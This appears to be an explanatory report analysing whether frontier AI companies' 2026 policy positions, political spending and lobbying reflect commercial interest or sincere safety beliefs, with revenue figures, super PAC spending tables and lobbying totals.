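Anthropic charges mainly by use, so it earns more when customers give Claude more work. Its revenue reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions and charges developers by use. Both companies lose revenue when customers move work to a cheaper open model.

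Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising. Google also sells cloud computing and access to Gemini, and Meta has begun to charge developers for Muse Wonder. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing, and Nvidia sells chips. SpaceX's AI unit, formerly xAI, sells access to Grok and rents out computing power. Its largest known computing customer is Anthropic, which agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

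Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At that rate, if a bank paid the developer of a closed model $100 for some work, about $55 would go to data centres and chips, leaving the developer $45 for everything else. If an open model could do the same work for $50 and the bank bought three times as much work, cloud companies and chipmakers would share $150 and the closed developer would get nothing. The closed developer would have to cut its price to win the bank back.

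This predicts the positions of Nvidia and Microsoft well, since both use open models to increase demand for their chips and cloud services, as The Indian Express reported in July. It also fits Palantir, which sells data software. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, complained on 1 July that charging businesses by the token had "gone completely wrong", according to AI Central. Palantir announced a plan with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for government agencies, and Karp signed the open-weights letter later that month.

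AI Central argues that Anthropic's three demands follow its commercial interests just as closely. That is clearly true of chip controls and action against distillation, which protect the money Anthropic spends on training. It is less clear for compulsory testing, because Anthropic would have to pass the tests too.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic as hard cases

OpenAI sells mostly closed models, which gave it a business reason to oppose the open-weights letter. But signing hurt its business very little, because the letter didn't commit anyone to publish a model. Refusing might have hurt it more, since many of the startups that wanted access to open models also buy closed ones.

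Google's position is harder to explain because it earns money from both closed and open models. It sells closed models, rents out the servers on which customers run open ones, and has invested in Anthropic. The Indian Express reported that Google and Amazon first tried to stay out of the July dispute, but Google then signed. Its business interests are equally consistent with signing, refusing or staying silent, so they do little to explain why it signed.

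Meta has less reason than Anthropic to protect the price of a model, yet it keeps its best one closed. This may be partly because Meta began to sell access to its models and so had revenue to protect. Publishing an older model while selling a newer one makes commercial sense. A company worried about safety would do the same, because the newest model is usually the most dangerous. If Meta published its best model after finding it safe, or withheld an obsolete model that it found dangerous, that would suggest it was acting on safety concerns rather than commercial ones.

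Anthropic supports rules that would bind it. One commercial explanation is that a rule puts a company at little competitive disadvantage if all its main rivals have to follow it too. Customers who worry about safety may also prefer a supplier that asked for the rule. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively and even to challenge the government. If he is right, the belief can be sincere and still serve the company's interests, because people who think the world is safer with their company in the lead have a moral reason to want it to grow.

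### Investors, suppliers and government customers

Anthropic depends heavily on other companies for computing power. It has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, as Hindustan Times reported, and expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). It also has contracts with Microsoft and SpaceX. Anthropic declined to sign the open-weights letter even though all four suppliers signed it.

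The suppliers have little formal power over such decisions. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that its strategic partners are the main holders of a class of non-voting shares. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake, can generally choose a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A supplier could still threaten to withhold computing power, though it would give up a very large customer.

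Amazon's behaviour is also hard to explain by commercial ties alone. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers, but Amazon's chief executive warned the White House about Fable 5, and the warning led to the model's suspension.

Nvidia fits the account better, because it needs the government's permission to sell advanced chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, Jensen Huang built a close relationship with President Trump and lobbied for months before the administration agreed in December 2025 to allow H200 sales. After Democrats won Congress, Nvidia looked for Democratic lobbyists. The Pentagon is also an important customer, but Anthropic still did not accept the military's terms.

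### What founders and staff believe

Dario Amodei has warned about dangerous AI for years, and Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits on military use is consistent with those warnings. At OpenAI, the clearest evidence that beliefs matter is staff opposition to a political donation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had planned to give a second $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that wants light regulation of AI. He backed out after what NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* called "massive pushback" from employees.

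Brockman's first gift also shows why it is hard to attribute one belief to a whole company. While Brockman, OpenAI's president, was funding a group that wanted light regulation, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory testing. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Elon Musk has called for AI regulation, but his company xAI sued two states over their AI laws. His beliefs can explain this only if they are narrower than his calls for regulation. Beliefs also don't explain Sam Altman's changes of position since 2023 well. His beliefs may have changed each time, but then something else has to explain why they changed.

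### What the incidents changed

OpenAI's September proposals are the best evidence that developers change their positions by learning from incidents. Chris Lehane told Curi and Fried (2026, *The AI industry's contradictions take center stage in Washington, Silicon Valley*) that rapid progress in AI had prompted the company to "revisit past assumptions". The notification rule OpenAI proposed also closely fits the Hugging Face break-in.

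But other companies drew different lessons from the same break-in. OpenAI executives took it as proof that even models in a closed test environment are dangerous enough to need regulation. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concluded that defenders need open models and planned a march in San Francisco to support them. Both companies gained from the lessons their leaders drew. Anthropic had called for compulsory testing a month before the break-in, probably because of Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

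Incidents may also change what companies say faster than what they do. Curi and Fried reported complaints from lawmakers in both parties that company officials welcomed regulation in general but were less helpful with the details. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said he lost trust in OpenAI after the break-in and after it withdrew from testifying at a hearing. A senior Democratic aide described OpenAI as easy to reach and frank about its disagreements, but called the industry as a whole slow and indecisive.

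### Money in the 2026 midterms

Most of the AI money in the elections went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks dominated. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

| Network | Main known backers | Total spending | Congressional candidates who won |
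|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Greg Brockman | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | Dario Amodei and other AI safety advocates; Anthropic funds a related nonprofit | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

NDTV Profit reported these totals, and the Public First figure is the group's own. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that a tracker by the writer Molly White counted only $79 million from AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats. These totals probably include spending the tracker leaves out, such as advertising in state elections.

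Andreessen and Horowitz, who founded a venture capital firm together, gave $25 million each. Their gifts and Brockman's were personal, so they are good evidence of what the three men want from Congress but only indirect evidence of OpenAI's position. Amodei's $1 million gift to Public First was also personal.

Anthropic separately gave company money to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the network, including $20 million that Reuters reported in July. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. The gift may still have helped the network's election work if it freed other donors' money for it.

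Meta used company money for elections more directly. In 2025 it set up the American Technology Excellence Project, to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry, and a separate committee for California. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races that year. Because Meta controls these committees, their choices are better evidence of the company's aims than Brockman's gifts are of OpenAI's. Musk spent over $445 million, far more than either network, but on much broader aims than AI policy.

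The most expensive race was the June Democratic congressional primary involving Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on this race, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries.

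The networks became more cautious after that. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future's largest expense in those races was the $4.8 million that committees linked to it spent on Darline Graham, a Republican who ran for the Senate in South Carolina and lost. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Public First had some successes. It helped to elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, partly through a $3 million transfer to a committee that supported him, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. It also helped Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

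### Why wins do not prove influence

Leading the Future's candidates won about 85% of their races, but many were running in safe seats and would have won anyway. Counting dollars instead of candidates can give a very different result. In *Election results*, White looked at the primaries for 88 seats where AI and cryptocurrency committees had spent money. The committees achieved their goal in 80 of them, or 91%, but only 72% of their money went to the winning side because the races they lost were expensive.

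The national results suggest that party mattered more than money. Only 44% of the $3.2 billion that outside groups spent on general-election races backed the winner, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026). WinSenate, a Democratic committee, spent all of its $281.5 million backing winners, while its Republican counterpart, SLF PAC, spent only 3% of its $345.1 million that way. Democrats' victories that year explain this gap better than any difference in skill at choosing candidates or making advertisements.

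Even when money helps a candidate win, the donor may not get the policy it wanted. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Lasher's victory over Bores is weak evidence that voters reject AI rules.

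But a group can have influence without winning races. Other politicians who saw what Leading the Future spent against Bores may decide not to sponsor an AI bill. Blocking a bill is also easier than passing one, as Leading the Future's spokesman hinted after the election. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, though, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than AI money. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

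Researchers could test for influence by pairing lawmakers who belong to the same party, represent similar districts and previously held similar views on AI, but only one of whom received help from a network. If the lawmakers who received help moved towards the network's position on the FRONTIER Act and their counterparts didn't, that would be much better evidence of influence than a count of wins.

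### What companies spend on lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending to Congress every quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all set spending records between July and September 2026. Their combined spending rose 23% from the previous quarter and 61% from a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The table combines figures from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026).

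| Company | Period | Federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2025 | $26.29 million | *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* |
| Meta | July to September 2026 | $5.9 million | Gold |
| Google | January to June 2026 | About $6.5 million | Digi.no |
| Microsoft | January to June 2026 | About $5 million | Digi.no |
| Nvidia | January to September 2026 | $6.04 million | Infobae |
| Anthropic | January to September 2026 | $5.64 million | Digi.no and Infobae |
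| OpenAI | January to September 2026 | $3.75 million | Digi.no and Infobae |

The comparison is approximate. Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, while Anthropic and OpenAI use the one in the lobbying law. According to Infobae, this is why POGO's combined third-quarter figure of $7.5 million is higher than the $5.79 million total in the three companies' filings. Meta, Google and Microsoft lobby on many subjects besides frontier AI, so their totals overstate what they spend lobbying on it.

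The number of lobbyists also grew. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 in the first quarter, and the campaign group Issue One (2026) counted 324 in the second.

Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that lobbying filings list subjects but not whether a company supports or opposes each clause, so spending totals don't show which side a company is on. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls in the third quarter and spent almost the same amount in total, but Anthropic wants tighter controls and Nvidia wants looser ones. Public First's spending and Anthropic's positions show that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no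 regulation".

The subjects companies lobby on can still be informative. OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection for competitors that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Companies might need such protection to warn each other about dangerous models or to agree on a slowdown. It could also help them coordinate in ways that hurt customers, so Congress would have to define carefully what they may share.

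### What systematic studies can show

The Financial Times measured how often companies use words related to risk. In 2026 Anthropic used about 5 per 1,000 words and OpenAI about 0.6. This is good evidence of a difference in emphasis, but a company's word choice can reflect its marketing as well as its fears, and it also depends on the type of document. Anthropic's share prospectus includes more than 90 pages of risk factors, partly because securities law requires companies to warn investors.

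Submissions to government consultations allow a fairer comparison, because the companies answer the same questions at about the same time. When the White House sought ideas for its AI Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI and Google both asked for relief from state rules, while Anthropic focused on government testing of models and tighter chip controls. These submissions show what each company was willing to ask of a particular administration in public. They may leave out private requests, and they go out of date quickly, as OpenAI's did.

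Interviews can reveal some of what happens in private. In a 2024 study, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The study helps identify where influence might occur, but it can't measure how often companies succeed.

In July 2026 seven experts graded nine developers' practices for the Future of Life Institute, covering risk assessment, governance and four other areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI came seventh, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. The experts relied on public data and a company survey, which xAI and Mistral didn't answer. A low grade can therefore reflect poor safety, poor disclosure or both. Mistral, which came last, objected that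 the method didn't suit its approach to developing models.

Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* compares the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves with the ones they write to comply with the law. OpenAI has one of each, and only the one written for California and the EU has separate tiers for manipulation and loss of control. Such differences suggest which risks a company would give less attention if the law didn't require it to address them. The author rewrote the paper from a draft by Anthropic's Fable 5, so one of the companies under study also supplied a research tool.

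### How to tell belief from self-interest

The best evidence of sincere belief is an act that costs a company money and that a purely commercial rival would avoid. Anthropic has acted this way several times. It gave up Pentagon work to keep its two limits, and it disclosed in its share prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that it has taken bold stands at substantial cost.

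He thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. By his account, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would slow down only if the whole industry did, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Companies have a legal reason not to promise investors more than they can deliver. The training delay that Anthropic announced a month later is better evidence than the wording of the prospectus.

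An act that hurts a company's business can also benefit it. A company known for caution may attract researchers and nervous customers, and Amodei says that Anthropic's safety practices help it recruit. The most convincing evidence of sincere belief would be support for a rule that hurts the company more than its competitors. For Nvidia, that could mean backing a limit on chip sales to China. Meta could accept a fixed review period before it publishes weights, and OpenAI could accept a government veto over its releases. Anthropic could support a rule that made it easier for open-weight developers to pass safety tests, if independent evaluators found the rule safe.

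Changes in a company's business can also help show whether belief or commercial interest explains its positions. Anthropic has had public shareholders since 19 November 2026, and they may press for faster releases. If they do, and it still accepts costly delays and supports stricter state laws, the case for sincere belief will be stronger. Meta increasingly sells models, and if its enthusiasm for open weights fades as that revenue grows, commercial interest will be the more likely explanation.
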